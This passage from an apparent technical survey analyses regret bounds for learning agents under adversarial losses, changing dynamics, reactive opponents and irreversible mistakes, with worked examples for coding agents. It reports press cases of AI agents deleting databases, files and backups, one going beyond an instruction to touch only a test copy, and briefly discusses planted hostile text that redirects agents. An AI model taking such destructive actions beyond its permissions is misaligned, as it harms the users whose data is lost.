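Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions*, avoid the problem by returning to treating every policy as an expert. An oblivious adversary chooses the losses and dynamics at each step, and the learner sees both in full afterwards. The learner can therefore calculate what it would have lost at that step if it had followed any given policy from the start. Each policy then has an ordinary sequence of losses, so a standard expert algorithm can compare the policies.

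The learner still has to act in states that its earlier policies produced. For this reason, the algorithm usually keeps its current policy and switches with a probability of at most $\sqrt{\ln|\Pi|/T}$ per step, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies. If every policy mixes with the same $\tau$ under all the dynamics the adversary may choose, the influence of the old policy soon fades, and the expected regret is at most

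$$(4+2\tau^2)\sqrt{T\ln|\Pi|}+\ln|\Pi|.$$

The repository with random resets meets this condition. With a 2% chance of a reset after each task, its mixing time is about 49.5 regardless of the chance that a repair succeeds, so the adversary may change that chance at every task. With four deterministic policies, the bound guarantees an average regret of at most 0.1 after 3.3 billion tasks. In a deployment of that length, the agent would switch policy very rarely, at most about once every 49,000 tasks. The bound still requires only about half as many tasks as the 2009 bound for MDP-E, which needed 6.7 billion with fixed dynamics.

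The bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of policies, but the algorithm is hard to run because it keeps a weight for each policy, and the repository with ten files has $2^{1024}$ of them. An early version of the paper leaves open whether an efficient algorithm exists for the general case. According to Schlisselberg and colleagues, the published version shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve sublinear regret in sessions where all the dynamics are adversarial, even with full information.

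### If the learner sees only what happened

A deployed assistant sees how a user replied to its message, but not how the same user would have replied to a different one. With this feedback, the number of sessions needed to learn can grow exponentially with the length of each session.

The proof constructs a problem that works like a combination lock. Suppose that a session has $H$ steps with $A$ actions at each, and that one secret sequence of actions has a slightly lower expected loss than all the others. The process has two states. One means "right so far" and the other means "already wrong", but the adversary tosses a coin at every step of every session to decide which is which. Observing the state therefore gives the learner no information, and it has to test each of the $A^H$ sequences separately. If the meaning of the states stayed the same, the learner could find the right actions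 one at a time.

*No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, Rouyer and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2021 lower bound of this kind, of order $\min\{K,\sqrt{2^H K}\}$ after $K$ sessions of $H$ tasks each. With 50 tasks per session, the regret can be linear in $K$ until $K$ reaches $2^{50}$, about $10^{15}$. Schlisselberg and colleagues extend the result to any number of actions $A$ and states $S$, and prove that the regret is of order $\sqrt{A^H S K}$, up to logarithmic factors. From here on in this section, $S$ is the number of states possible at each step, not the total over all steps.

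The comparators in that result are policies that depend only on the current state. When the dynamics are fixed, some policy of this kind is always optimal. But if the dynamics vary between sessions, the earlier part of a session can reveal which dynamics apply. For example, suppose a payment tool recovers after one retry in some weeks and never recovers in others. After two failed retries, the agent should hand the case to a person, even if the screen looks the same as it did after the first.

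*Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the learner with policies that may use the whole history of the session. It gives an algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{(SA)^H K}$ and a matching lower bound. This regret is sublinear in $K$, which earlier work had not achieved when all the dynamics are adversarial, but the factor $(SA)^{H/2}$ is enormous even for short sessions.

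The regret is exponential because the dynamics are hidden. Schlisselberg and colleagues show that the regret is polynomial in $H$ if the learner sees the full dynamics after each session, even when it sees only the losses of its own actions. This distinction matters for coding agents because a developer can often find out what other commands would have done by running them in a saved copy of the workspace, but can't test other messages on a user who has already read the agent's message.

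### Dynamics that change only a little

Jin and colleagues assume that the dynamics stay close to some fixed $P'$ and measure the total deviation:

$$C\;=\;\min_{P'}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{s,a}\big\|P_k(\cdot\mid s,a)-P'(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\|_1,$$

where the maximum is over the states possible at step $h$. The total $C$ is zero if the dynamics never change and at most $2HK$. Their algorithm's regret is of order $\sqrt K+C$, ignoring other factors, and it doesn't need to know $C$ in advance.

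This bound is useful when the trouble is temporary. Suppose a tool breaks down completely in 20 of 10,000 sessions of 50 tasks each. Each of the 1,000 affected tasks adds at most 2 to $C$, so $C$ is at most 2,000. If the hidden constant is 1, this adds at most 0.004 per task to the bound, averaged over the whole deployment.

A lasting change can make $C$ grow in proportion to the length of the deployment. Suppose that the chance of a successful repair is 0.1 in the first half of the deployment and 0.2 in the second. No single $P'$ is close to both, so $C$ grows by about 5 per session on average. The bound then allows an extra regret of about 0.1 per task, however long the deployment lasts. It allows the same extra regret if the chance rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.3. Spreading that rise over a longer deployment doesn't help, because $C$ measures the distance from one fixed $P'$, however gradual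 the change is.

The bound is also linear if one step in every session is completely unpredictable. Schlisselberg and colleagues cover this case by assuming that the dynamics are adversarial at $\Lambda$ fixed steps of each session and unknown but unchanging at the others. One of their motivating examples is a vulnerable router in a communication network.

They split the probability of reaching a state and taking an action into a part that stays the same and a part that changes:

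$$q_k(s,a)\;=\;\sum_c \mu(s,a,c)\,\varrho_k(c).$$

Here $c$ lists the state, the action and the next state at each adversarial step so far. The factor $\varrho_k(c)$ is the chance that those actions lead to those next states in session $k$. The factor $\mu(s,a,c)$ is the chance of everything else, including the learner's own choices, and doesn't depend on what the adversary does. The expected loss is therefore the sum of $\mu(s,a,c)$ times $\varrho_k(c)\,\ell_k(s,a)$. The learner can treat $\varrho_k(c)\,\ell_k(s,a)$ as the loss for the session and choose $\mu$ much as O-REPS chooses $q$. This turns changes in the dynamics into changes in the losses, which are already allowed to be arbitrary.

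The list of possible $c$ still grows exponentially, but with $\Lambda$ rather than $H$. When the adversarial steps are consecutive, the leading term of the regret is $H\sqrt{K S^{\Lambda+2}A^{\Lambda+1}}$ against policies that use the session's history and $H\sqrt{K S^{3}A^{\Lambda+1}}$ against policies that use only the current state. The algorithm for the current-state case is not efficient.

The following table shows how many sessions are needed for each bound to guarantee an average regret of at most 0.1 per step when $S=A=H=10$. It sets all hidden constants and logarithmic factors to 1, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

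| Adversarial steps | What the learner sees | Comparator uses | Sessions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Its own path | Current state | 10 million |
| Two, consecutive | Its own path | Current state | 175 million |
| Two, consecutive | Its own path | Session's history | 1.2 billion |
| All | Its own path | Current state | $10^{11}$ |
| All | Its own path | Session's history | $10^{20}$ |
| All | All losses and dynamics afterwards | Current state | 23,000 |

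Limiting the adversary to two steps reduces the requirement by a factor of almost $10^{11}$ when the comparator uses the session's history. To achieve the very good figure in the last row, the algorithm has to compare $10^{100}$ policies.

The two-step figures also apply only if the learner knows which steps are adversarial. If it doesn't, the method of Schlisselberg and colleagues runs one copy of the algorithm for each possible choice of steps and learns which copy does best. This adds a term of order $K^{2/3}$ to the regret. Cutting that term's contribution to the average regret tenfold takes 1,000 times as many sessions, compared with 100 times for a term of order $\sqrt K$. Schlisselberg and colleagues doubt that this rate is the best possible.

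### A comparator that may change too

A learner can have low regret in a changing world and still do poorly. Suppose a user wants short answers in odd weeks and long ones in even weeks, and the wrong length has a loss of 1. Any fixed length loses 0.5 per week on average, so a learner that also averages 0.5 has no regret against the best fixed length, even though switching each week to match the user would reduce the loss to 0.

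*Dynamic Regret of Online Markov Decision Processes* makes this objection to fixed comparators and instead uses *dynamic regret*, the learner's loss minus that of any chosen sequence of policies. No learner can guarantee low regret against a comparator that changes arbitrarily often, so the bound grows with $P_T$, the total change in the comparator's action probabilities. For sessions that reset, the dynamic regret is of order $H\sqrt{K(1+P_T)}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. A comparator that never changes has $P_T=0$, which gives the rate of O-REPS. If the comparator changes only a few times, the regret is still of order $\sqrt K$. But if it has to switch every week, $P_T$ grows in proportion to the length of the deployment, and so does the bound.

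For a continuing process with mixing time $\tau$, the bound is of order $\sqrt{\tau T(1+\tau P_T)}+\tau^2P_T$. The last term is there because every change of policy takes time to have its full effect. If the hidden constant is 1 and $\tau\approx49.5$, each unit of change in the comparator can add about 2,450 to the regret.

These bounds allow the losses to change but assume that the dynamics are fixed and known. Other researchers have studied dynamic regret when the dynamics change too. According to the same paper, Wei and Luo found a general method in 2021 for converting suitable algorithms for unchanging environments into algorithms for changing ones, without knowing in advance how much will change. These results count changes from one session to the next, so a single lasting update to a tool counts once, whereas in the measure of Jin and colleagues it counts again in every later session.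 However, the losses must come from a probability distribution that changes slowly or rarely, so the guarantee no longer covers every sequence of losses.

Dynamic regret is closer to what the low-stakes argument for deployment needs, because the aligned model in that argument may have to improve along with the AI. Dynamic regret still requires that the learner could not have influenced the changes.

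### Opponents that react to the learner

So far the adversary could change the dynamics in any way, but it had to choose the changes in advance. The comparator therefore faces the same changes as the learner. If users or attackers respond to the learner's past behaviour, a different policy would have led to different changes. The relevant measure is then policy regret, which evaluates the comparator under the reactions that its own actions would have provoked.

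Arora and colleagues proved that no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. The proof uses their earlier example, in which one particular first action makes every later loss 1, whatever the learner does afterwards. Any algorithm must take at least one of its $A$ actions first with probability $1/A$ or more, and an opponent that knows the algorithm can punish that action. The learner's expected loss over $T$ steps is then at least $(T-1)/A$, while a learner that always took some other action would lose nothing. With two actions, the expected regret after 1,000 steps is at least about 500.

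An opponent can also harm the learner by predicting its actions. In another example from the paper, the opponent copies the calculations of EXP3, a standard algorithm for bandit feedback, and sets each action's loss to the probability that EXP3 will take it. EXP3 then moves towards taking all actions equally often, and its loss grows linearly, whereas taking any single action throughout would have led to a sublinear loss.

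The problem is manageable when the opponent remembers only the last $m$ actions. The learner can then repeat each action for a block of steps and update once per block, using the average loss. Only the losses in the first $m$ steps of a block depend on actions from earlier blocks. With $m=20$ and blocks of 2,000 steps, these are 1% of all steps. With a suitable block length, Arora and colleagues obtain policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$ against the best single action.

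*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) improves the regret rate to $\sqrt T$ over $T$ sessions and allows for states that the learner cannot observe directly. It assumes that the opponent reacts in a fixed way to the learner's recent policies, with a memory that is bounded or fades geometrically, and that small changes in the learner's policy cause only small changes in the reaction. It also assumes that the learner's observations reveal differences in the underlying dynamics within a few steps. The algorithm keeps one policy until the data contradict the model behind it or a time limit runs out. The opponent's memory then adds only $mH\ln T$ to the regret, ignoring constants, where $m$ is the length of the memory in sessions and $H$ is the number of steps per session. With a memory of 20 sessions and 10,000 sessions of 50 steps each, this is about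 0.02 per step.

Reactions alone therefore do not prevent learning. Arora's conditions could hold for a user who trusts an assistant a little less after each recent mistake, but not for one who leaves for good after a single bad answer.

The choice of regret also affects what the learner learns to do. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. If both players minimise external regret, they end up defecting and earn 0.2 each per round. If both play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, they earn 0.6 each. Yet tit-for-tat has linear external regret, because defecting would have earned more if the other player had kept cooperating, although the other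 player would actually have stopped.

Liu and colleagues define a regret that accounts for these reactions, and tit-for-tat does well by this measure. They also prove that this regret grows linearly in the worst case unless there are limits on the players' memories and on how much the comparator changes. Even when each player has a short memory, the effects of a move may not fade. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, they take turns defecting forever, although each remembers only one move.

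### Which case fits users and tools?

These results suggest the following matches for a deployed assistant or agent.

| Cause of change | Closest case | Effect on regret |
|---|---|---|
| Different users from a stable population | Fixed dynamics | None beyond the earlier bounds |
| Slow change in users' habits | Lasting drift | Possibly a constant amount per step |
| Temporary failure of a tool | Bounded total change | Small |
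| Lasting update to a tool or website | A few changes | Small dynamic regret, if the losses are not adversarial |
| Users who react in a settled way and gradually forget | Fading memory | Of order $\sqrt T$, under Arora's conditions |
| Hostile text written in advance and read at fixed steps | A few adversarial steps | Sublinear, but exponential in the number of such steps |
| Attackers who adapt and keep records | None | No general guarantee |

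The first two rows affect every conversation, and the evidence about them comes largely from attempts to simulate users. Developers test and train assistants using language models in place of people. In Markov decision process terms, a simulator is a guess at the dynamics, so it should produce each possible reply with the right probability.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 customer service tasks for an airline and a shop. The simulators and the people played customers dealing with the same agent. The paper scored similarity to people on an index from 0 to 100 that combines style, information given, reactions, task outcomes and ratings. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

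Simulated users were too easy to deal with. They tended to give all the details at once and rarely got angry. Only 1% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29% of people's. The agent succeeded on 63.6% of the tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulators. If a failed task has a loss of 1, an agent with an average loss of 0.22 in simulation may therefore have an average loss of 0.36 with real customers. More practice with the same simulator would not reveal the difference. The problem is also hard to fix by instruction. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt based on their findings, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

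Newer simulators are better but still unreliable. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator called UserLM-2.0 with two main rewards, one for conveying what the user wants and one for fooling a detector that learns to tell simulated users from real ones. It produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. The test for validity was fairly lenient. A conversation had to cover at least 80% of the user's aims, end properly, pass some basic checks and look human to at least one of three detectors. The conversations in training had at most five user turns.

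*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more optimistic and concludes that simulators with detailed user profiles can be an effective, cheap substitute for human evaluators. The findings are compatible because comparing assistants is easier than predicting users. A simulator that makes every assistant look 14 points better still ranks them correctly, but a learner that plans with the simulator needs its probabilities to be right.

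Predicting what one person will do next is even harder. *Shop-R1* (2025) trained a model on real online shopping sessions, and the model predicted the shopper's exact next action 27.7% of the time. This does not show that shoppers' behavior is unstable, because outcomes can be hard to predict even when the dynamics never change. For example, if a repair always has a 0.5 chance of success, nobody can expect to predict its result more than half the time. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) calls exact prediction a strict test and finds that models trained on shopping data browse, compare and revise their searches in broadly human patterns.

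The shopping results also show how an incomplete state can look like changing dynamics. The accuracy of the model in *Shop-R1* fell to 14.7% when it saw the content of only the latest web page instead of all the pages in the session. If a learner's state leaves out something that matters, the same state will lead to different results on different days. Adding the missing part can make the dynamics stable again, but it increases the number of states.

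Overall, this evidence supports treating users as a population whose behaviour is regular but not known to the learner in advance. The best sign of regularity is the agreement between separate groups in the study by Zhou and colleagues. But those groups were mostly English-speaking Americans playing a role. The study also didn't follow the same people for months, so it can't rule out the kind of slow drift that adds a constant amount to the bound of Jin and colleagues.

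### How assistants change the people who use them

An assistant can itself cause drift. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) notes that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and that conversations about politics can shift their views. The paper compares AI with ordinary people, people selected for their persuasiveness, and elite debaters, including four world champions. It finds AI more persuasive than the experts.

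The effect on the bounds depends on the size of the shift. If an assistant's influence leads 1% of users to switch from one reply to another, the distance between the old and new dynamics is 0.02. If 20% of users switch, it is 0.4. A lasting addition of 0.02 to the regret per step would be tolerable, but an addition of 0.4 would make the bound nearly useless. These figures describe only the size of the change. The bound of Jin and colleagues also assumes that the dynamics are set in advance, whereas here the assistant causes the change.

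Political opinion is only one part of how a user responds. People may also learn to write better requests, check fewer answers or stop asking about things the assistant does badly, and we can infer little about these changes from evidence about opinions. Some of them would lower the measured loss without any improvement in the work. For example, if users come to expect less, they rate the same work more favourably. The usual regret doesn't reflect this, because the comparator is scored using the same, more lenient ratings.

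### Tools, websites and hostile text

Software tends to behave the same way until an update and differently afterwards, so methods designed for a few lasting changes suit it better than methods based on a limit on total deviation. Developers can remove much of the change by keeping an agent on one version of a tool, or they can include the version number in the state. They can do neither with a website that belongs to someone else and looks different from one visit to the next.

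Hostile text is the hardest case. An agent that reads web pages, emails or documents may find instructions that an attacker planted to redirect it. The model of Schlisselberg and colleagues applies if the attacker wrote the text without knowing how the agent would respond and the agent reads outside material only at two known steps. A developer could limit an agent to two such steps, but many agents decide for themselves when to open a page, so any step may be adversarial and the number of adversarial steps may differ between sessions.

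If such attacks are rare, the average regret may stay low. One fully compromised step in every 1,000 sessions adds at most 0.002 per session to the total deviation, as Jin and colleagues measure it. But regret counts each bad step as a loss of at most 1, so low average regret is reassuring only when a single compromised step can't do much harm.

Attackers can also probe a system and adapt to its defences, which Arora gives as an example of an opponent that reacts. But real attackers may not meet the conditions of the theorem. They can keep records of every attempt, so their memory need not fade, and they can share what they find. A tiny change in the agent's policy may also make them switch to a different method, whereas the theorem requires small changes to have small effects. Without such conditions, the impossibility result of Arora and colleagues applies, and neither more training data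 nor a better algorithm can restore a general guarantee.

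## What if a mistake is slow to repair or cannot be undone?

A learner that can always recover from a mistake, even slowly, can still keep its regret to order $\sqrt T$ if it sees the loss of every action. If it sees only the losses of the actions it takes, its regret can grow like $T^{2/3}$. If some mistakes are permanent, no learner can guarantee sublinear regret without prior knowledge or help.

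One kind of help is a mentor the learner can ask what to do. With a mentor, sublinear regret is possible even when mistakes are permanent, but the learner has to recognise when to ask. In 2026 several AI agents deleted important data without asking anyone.

### Mixing, communicating processes and traps

The proof for MDP-E, which runs an expert algorithm in every state, requires every policy to mix. A weaker assumption is that the process is *communicating*, meaning that for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second in finite expected time. *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) stresses the difference between "every" and "some". A single policy that gets stuck violates the mixing assumption, but the process is still communicating if other policies connect each pair of states. Even the unichain condition, which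 is weaker than mixing, fails if two states each have an action that leaves the state unchanged, so it fails in any workspace where an agent may leave things as they are.

| Assumption | What it requires | When Clean/Tangled satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Every policy mixes | The influence of the starting state fades under every policy | With random resets, for any $p$ |
| The process is communicating | Some policy leads from any state to any other | Without resets, if $p>0$ |
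| None | Nothing, so there may be states the process can never leave | Always, including $p=0$ without resets |

(Strictly, a mixing process may also have states that it soon leaves for good under every policy, but these cause no lasting trouble.)

The *diameter* $D$ of a process is the largest expected number of steps the learner needs to get from one state to another by the fastest route. In the repository, $D$ is 10 if $p=0.1$. If $p=0$, $D$ is infinite and the stakes are no longer low.

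The theorems treat $p>0$ and $p=0$ as separate cases, but in practice a very small $p$ is much like $p=0$. With $p=0.0001$, the process is communicating, but a Tangled repository has a 90% chance of still being Tangled after 1,000 careful edits.

### How a learner catches up with a better policy

A learner that changes its policy in a mixing process can wait for the old policy's influence to fade, but in a communicating process it may have to move to the state the new policy would have reached by now. *Learning in Online MDPs* (Chandrasekaran and Tewari, 2022) used this idea to prove the first regret bounds of order $\sqrt T$ for communicating processes, assuming full information, known dynamics and an oblivious adversary.

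An expert algorithm decides which policy to follow and rarely switches. After each switch, the learner makes the journey and then follows the new policy. If there are about $\sqrt T$ switches and each journey has a bounded expected length, the journeys add at most a constant multiple of $\sqrt T$ to the regret.

The learner must reach the right state at the right time. Suppose $p=1$ and the adversary adds a loss of 1 to both kinds of edit on every even task. The policy "hasty when Clean, careful when Tangled" alternates between the two states. If the repository is Clean on odd tasks, the policy's average loss is 0.5 per task. If it is Clean on even tasks, the policy's loss is 1 on every task.

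When the dynamics are deterministic, every deterministic policy eventually repeats a cycle of states, so the experts can be cycles. Chandrasekaran and Tewari choose among them with *follow the perturbed leader*. This algorithm adds a random amount to each cycle's total loss at the start, then always follows the cycle with the lowest total. The random amounts are large compared with the loss of one step, so the algorithm seldom switches cycles. There may be too many cycles to list, but each cycle's random amount is a sum of numbers attached to individual states and actions, and linear programming can efficiently find the cycle with the lowest total.

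The regret is of order $\gamma|S|^3\sqrt{T\ln(|S||A|)}$, where $\gamma$ is the period of the process. The period is 1 if some state has an action that leaves it unchanged. With 1,024 states, two actions, $\gamma=1$ and a hidden constant of 1, the bound guarantees an average regret of at most 0.1 only after about $10^{21}$ steps.

Random dynamics make the journey harder, because the learner cannot know where the new policy would have ended up. It has to reproduce the probabilities of all the places where the policy might be. Chandrasekaran and Tewari assume that one state has a "do nothing" action, so that the learner can wait there. The journey then goes as follows:

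1. The learner takes the fastest route to the waiting state.
2. It draws a target state at random, using the probabilities that the new policy would produce a fixed number of steps later.
3. It tries to be in the target state after exactly that number of steps.
4. If it succeeds, it adopts the new policy with a probability that compensates for some targets being easier to hit than others. Otherwise it starts again.

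The paper bounds the expected length of the journey by $48D^2$, or 4,800 tasks for $D=10$. Its argument supports a tighter bound of $12D^2$, because each attempt succeeds with a probability of at least $1/(4D)$ and takes at most $3D$ steps on average. The regret is of order $D^2\sqrt{T|S|\ln|A|}$.

In Clean/Tangled with $p=0.1$, the journey is much shorter than either figure. The agent can wait in Clean by making careful edits, and from there a single edit is certain to reach whichever state it needs. The journey takes at most 11 tasks on average, ten for the repair and one for the last edit. There are four deterministic policies, so suppose that the expert algorithm's regret and the number of changes are both $\sqrt{T\ln4}$. The average regret is then at most 0.1 after about 20,000 tasks. If the journey took 4,800 tasks, the same calculation would give 3.2 billion tasks.

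The algorithm for random dynamics is slow because it treats every policy as an expert. Chandrasekaran and Tewari also give an efficient version, which relies on a planning program that finds the best policy for any known losses. This version requires the process to start in each state with probability at least some $\alpha > 0$, and its regret grows with $1/\sqrt\alpha$. With 1,024 states, $1/\sqrt\alpha$ is at least 32. A workspace that always starts Clean does not meet the starting requirement.

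### The price of bandit feedback

With bandit feedback, regret of order $\sqrt T$ is still possible if there is no state, or if every policy mixes and visits every state often enough. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proved that in communicating processes an oblivious adversary can force larger regret, of order $T^{2/3}$ up to logarithmic factors, even if the dynamics are deterministic and known.

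The proof concerns a bandit problem in which the learner incurs an extra loss of 1 whenever it changes its action. This is a simple Markov decision process in which the state is the previous action, so the learner can reach any state from any other in one step.

The adversary makes the losses of all actions rise and fall together at random, but keeps one action better than the rest by about $T^{-1/3}$. A learner that repeats the same action can't tell whether its losses are low because of the action or the common fluctuation. To find out, it has to change actions and compare the losses before and after. Finding the better action takes about $T^{2/3}$ changes, which add about $T^{2/3}$ to the learner's loss. A learner that makes far fewer changes never finds the better action and loses about $T^{-1/3}$ per step, or about $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ steps. With full information, the learner would see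 the difference immediately.

A coding agent faces the same dilemma if the only way to find out whether the user would prefer a different test framework is to convert all the tests, which it may then have to convert back.

The rate describes growth in the very long run. For two actions and a million steps, Dekel and colleagues' explicit lower bound is only about 6, and it doesn't exceed $\sqrt T$ until $T$ is around $10^{23}$. The rate also depends on the adversary. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that switching costs don't affect the best achievable long-run regret when each action's rewards come from a fixed distribution.

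*Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback* (Dai, Luo and Chen, 2022) matched the $T^{2/3}$ rate for random dynamics, but its algorithm takes exponential time. A second, efficient algorithm, which again relies on a planning program, has regret of order $T^{5/6}$, so reducing the average regret tenfold takes a million times as many steps. Both algorithms must be given the dynamics. As far as Dai and colleagues knew, all other work on adversarial losses in processes that never reset also assumed known dynamics.

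### Why permanent mistakes defeat every learner

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example that matches Clean/Tangled with $p=0$. One action keeps the learner in a good state, and the other takes it to a bad state forever. In a second process, the effects of the two actions are swapped. The learner doesn't know which process it is in.

The argument is the same as for the opponent that punishes one particular first action forever. Whichever action the learner favours at step 1 is ruinous in one of the two processes. In that process, the learner's expected loss over 1,000 steps is at least 499.5, while the right policy loses nothing. The losses in this example never change, and seeing all of them doesn't help the learner, because they show which state is bad but not which action leads there.

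An untried action may be the only way to a much better future, so the learner can't rule it out, but trying it may ruin everything. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

In the repository, knowing the dynamics solves the problem, because an agent that knows which edit does the damage can be careful on every task. Its regret is at most 1 however the adversary sets the extra losses, since a hasty edit can reduce the agent's loss by at most 1, and every later task then has a loss of 1. In other processes, knowing the dynamics is not enough when losses are adversarial. Suppose an agent has to move a company's records to one of two systems and can never move them back. The adversary can give one system a loss of 0 and the other a loss of 1 from then on, and the agent cannot tell from the dynamics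 which system will have which loss.

Realised-state regret would again not show the damage. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for such a measure typically keep exploring at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### Learning with a mentor

Kosoy lets the learner delegate single decisions to an advisor, who never enters a trap and takes the best action with at least some minimum probability. The learner starts with a finite list of possible processes, and acts alone only if its action is safe in all those it hasn't yet ruled out. For an effective horizon of $T$ steps, the regret is at most of order $T^{3/4}$ and the number of delegated decisions at most of order $T^{1/4}$. However, both bounds grow quickly with the length of the list. With ten possible processes and a hidden constant of 1, the regret bound exceeds the largest possible regret even at a horizon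 of a million steps.

Plaut and colleagues do not use the list, and they allow infinitely many states. Their learner starts with no knowledge of the dynamics, never resets and never sees its rewards. At any step it can ask a mentor to show what they would do in the current state. Plaut and colleagues measure own-history regret against the mentor and aim for both the regret and the number of questions to be sublinear.

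The learner can stop asking only if an answer in one state is useful in others. Plaut and colleagues describe each state by $n$ numbers and assume *local generalization*:

$$\big\|P(\cdot\mid s,\pi^m(s))-P(\cdot\mid s,\pi^m(s'))\big\|_{\text{TV}}\;\le\;L\,\|s-s'\|,$$

where $\pi^m(s)$ is the mentor's action in $s$, and the left-hand side is the largest difference in the probability of any set of next states. If the learner is in $s$ and does what the mentor would do in $s'$, the result is therefore nearly right if the two states are close.

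At each step, the learner predicts the mentor's action. It then looks for the nearest earlier state in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If that state is more than a threshold $\varepsilon$ away from the current one, the learner asks for help and copies the mentor. Otherwise it usually takes the predicted action, but it also asks at random steps to improve its predictions.

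The proof consists of three reductions, each of which extends a guarantee to a harder problem:

1. **Occasional feedback.** A standard algorithm makes few errors in predicting the mentor if it hears the right answer after every step. If it asks at only about $k$ of the $T$ steps, the bound on its errors grows by a factor of roughly $T/k$.
2. **Irreparable harm.** The distance check ensures that the learner errs only near a state where the same action was right. Each error therefore adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the chance of a catastrophe.
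3. **Total reward.** A catastrophe can spoil at most the $T$ steps of the deployment. The regret is therefore at most about $T$ times the total added chance of catastrophe, plus the immediate loss from the errors.

With $k=T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ and $\varepsilon=T^{-1/(n+1)}$, the number of errors is of order $T^{1/(2n+2)}$, ignoring logarithmic and other factors. Multiplying the number of errors by $\varepsilon$ gives a total chance of catastrophe of order $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, and multiplying that chance by $T$ gives regret of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. The number of questions is of the same order as the regret.

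The chance of catastrophe over the whole run has to vanish, because even a small chance at each step adds up. If it is 1% at each of 1,000 steps, the chance of getting through all of them is about 0.004%. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), an earlier paper that deals only with avoiding catastrophe, also proves that a mentor and local generalization aren't enough by themselves. If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, a learner that asks for help at a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Both papers therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn.

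The exponent gets worse quickly as $n$ grows. The table sets all other factors to 1, so the average regret is also the share of steps at which the learner asks.

| Numbers describing a state, $n$ | Regret grows like | Average regret after a million steps | Steps needed for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $T^{3/4}$ | 0.03 | 10,000 times as many |
| 2 | $T^{5/6}$ | 0.1 | $10^{6}$ times as many |
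| 10 | $T^{21/22}$ | 0.53 | $10^{22}$ times as many |
| 100 | $T^{201/202}$ | 0.93 | $10^{202}$ times as many |

With ten numbers per state, the learner would still ask for help at about half of all steps. It asks this often because of the number of examples needed to cover a space with $n$ dimensions, not because mistakes can't be undone. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for processes in which every mistake is recoverable.

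The theorem also assumes fixed rewards, so it doesn't cover losses that an adversary changes. Because the learner imitates the mentor and ignores rewards, the proof might well extend to losses fixed in advance. But regret would still be measured against the mentor, not the best policy in hindsight. If the user's needs changed and the mentor's habits didn't, a learner with low regret would repeat the mentor's mistakes.

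### Would an agent know when to ask?

The learner must measure the distance between states perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which they call a major open problem. Two states can look alike and still differ in the one respect that makes an action irreversible. They respond that a suitable description would put such states far apart, but the learner then needs that description.

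For example, Antipov (2026) reported in July, in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 had confused the live and test environments and destroyed a database.

In another case, TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that the agent Claude Code allegedly deleted a developer's files. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, dates this to September and says the agent was explicitly told to change only a test copy. The agent misread where the copy ended because of a directory junction, a Windows link that makes one folder appear inside another.

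Even a good detector of unfamiliar situations may miss damage done during routine work. In November, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages (Tom's Hardware, *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*). Renumbering pages is a familiar task, so an agent that asks only about unfamiliar ones might not have asked about it.

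These are individual press reports, so we can't use them to estimate how often such failures happen or how often agents stop to ask. But the second reduction no longer holds if the distance check fails even once before a permanent mistake.

### Backups, approval steps and sandboxes

The professor, William Baude, got the files back. Cross attributes this to Dropbox's version history, which Claude couldn't reach. In the model, a backup acts like a random reset that provides a way out of the trap. If $p=0$ but someone restores a good copy with probability 0.05 after each task, a single hasty edit leads to a loss of about 20 instead of the loss of the whole remaining deployment.

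This works only if the restored state is as good as the old one. In the case Antipov describes, the backups saved only part of the data, and the rest was lost permanently. The backup must also be out of the agent's reach. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reported in April that a coding agent had erased a company's database in nine seconds. The agent also deleted the backups, according to Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*. If an agent can do this, the model needs another state, "Tangled without a backup", which the process can never leave. A backup also cannot recall an email or make a leaked password secret again.

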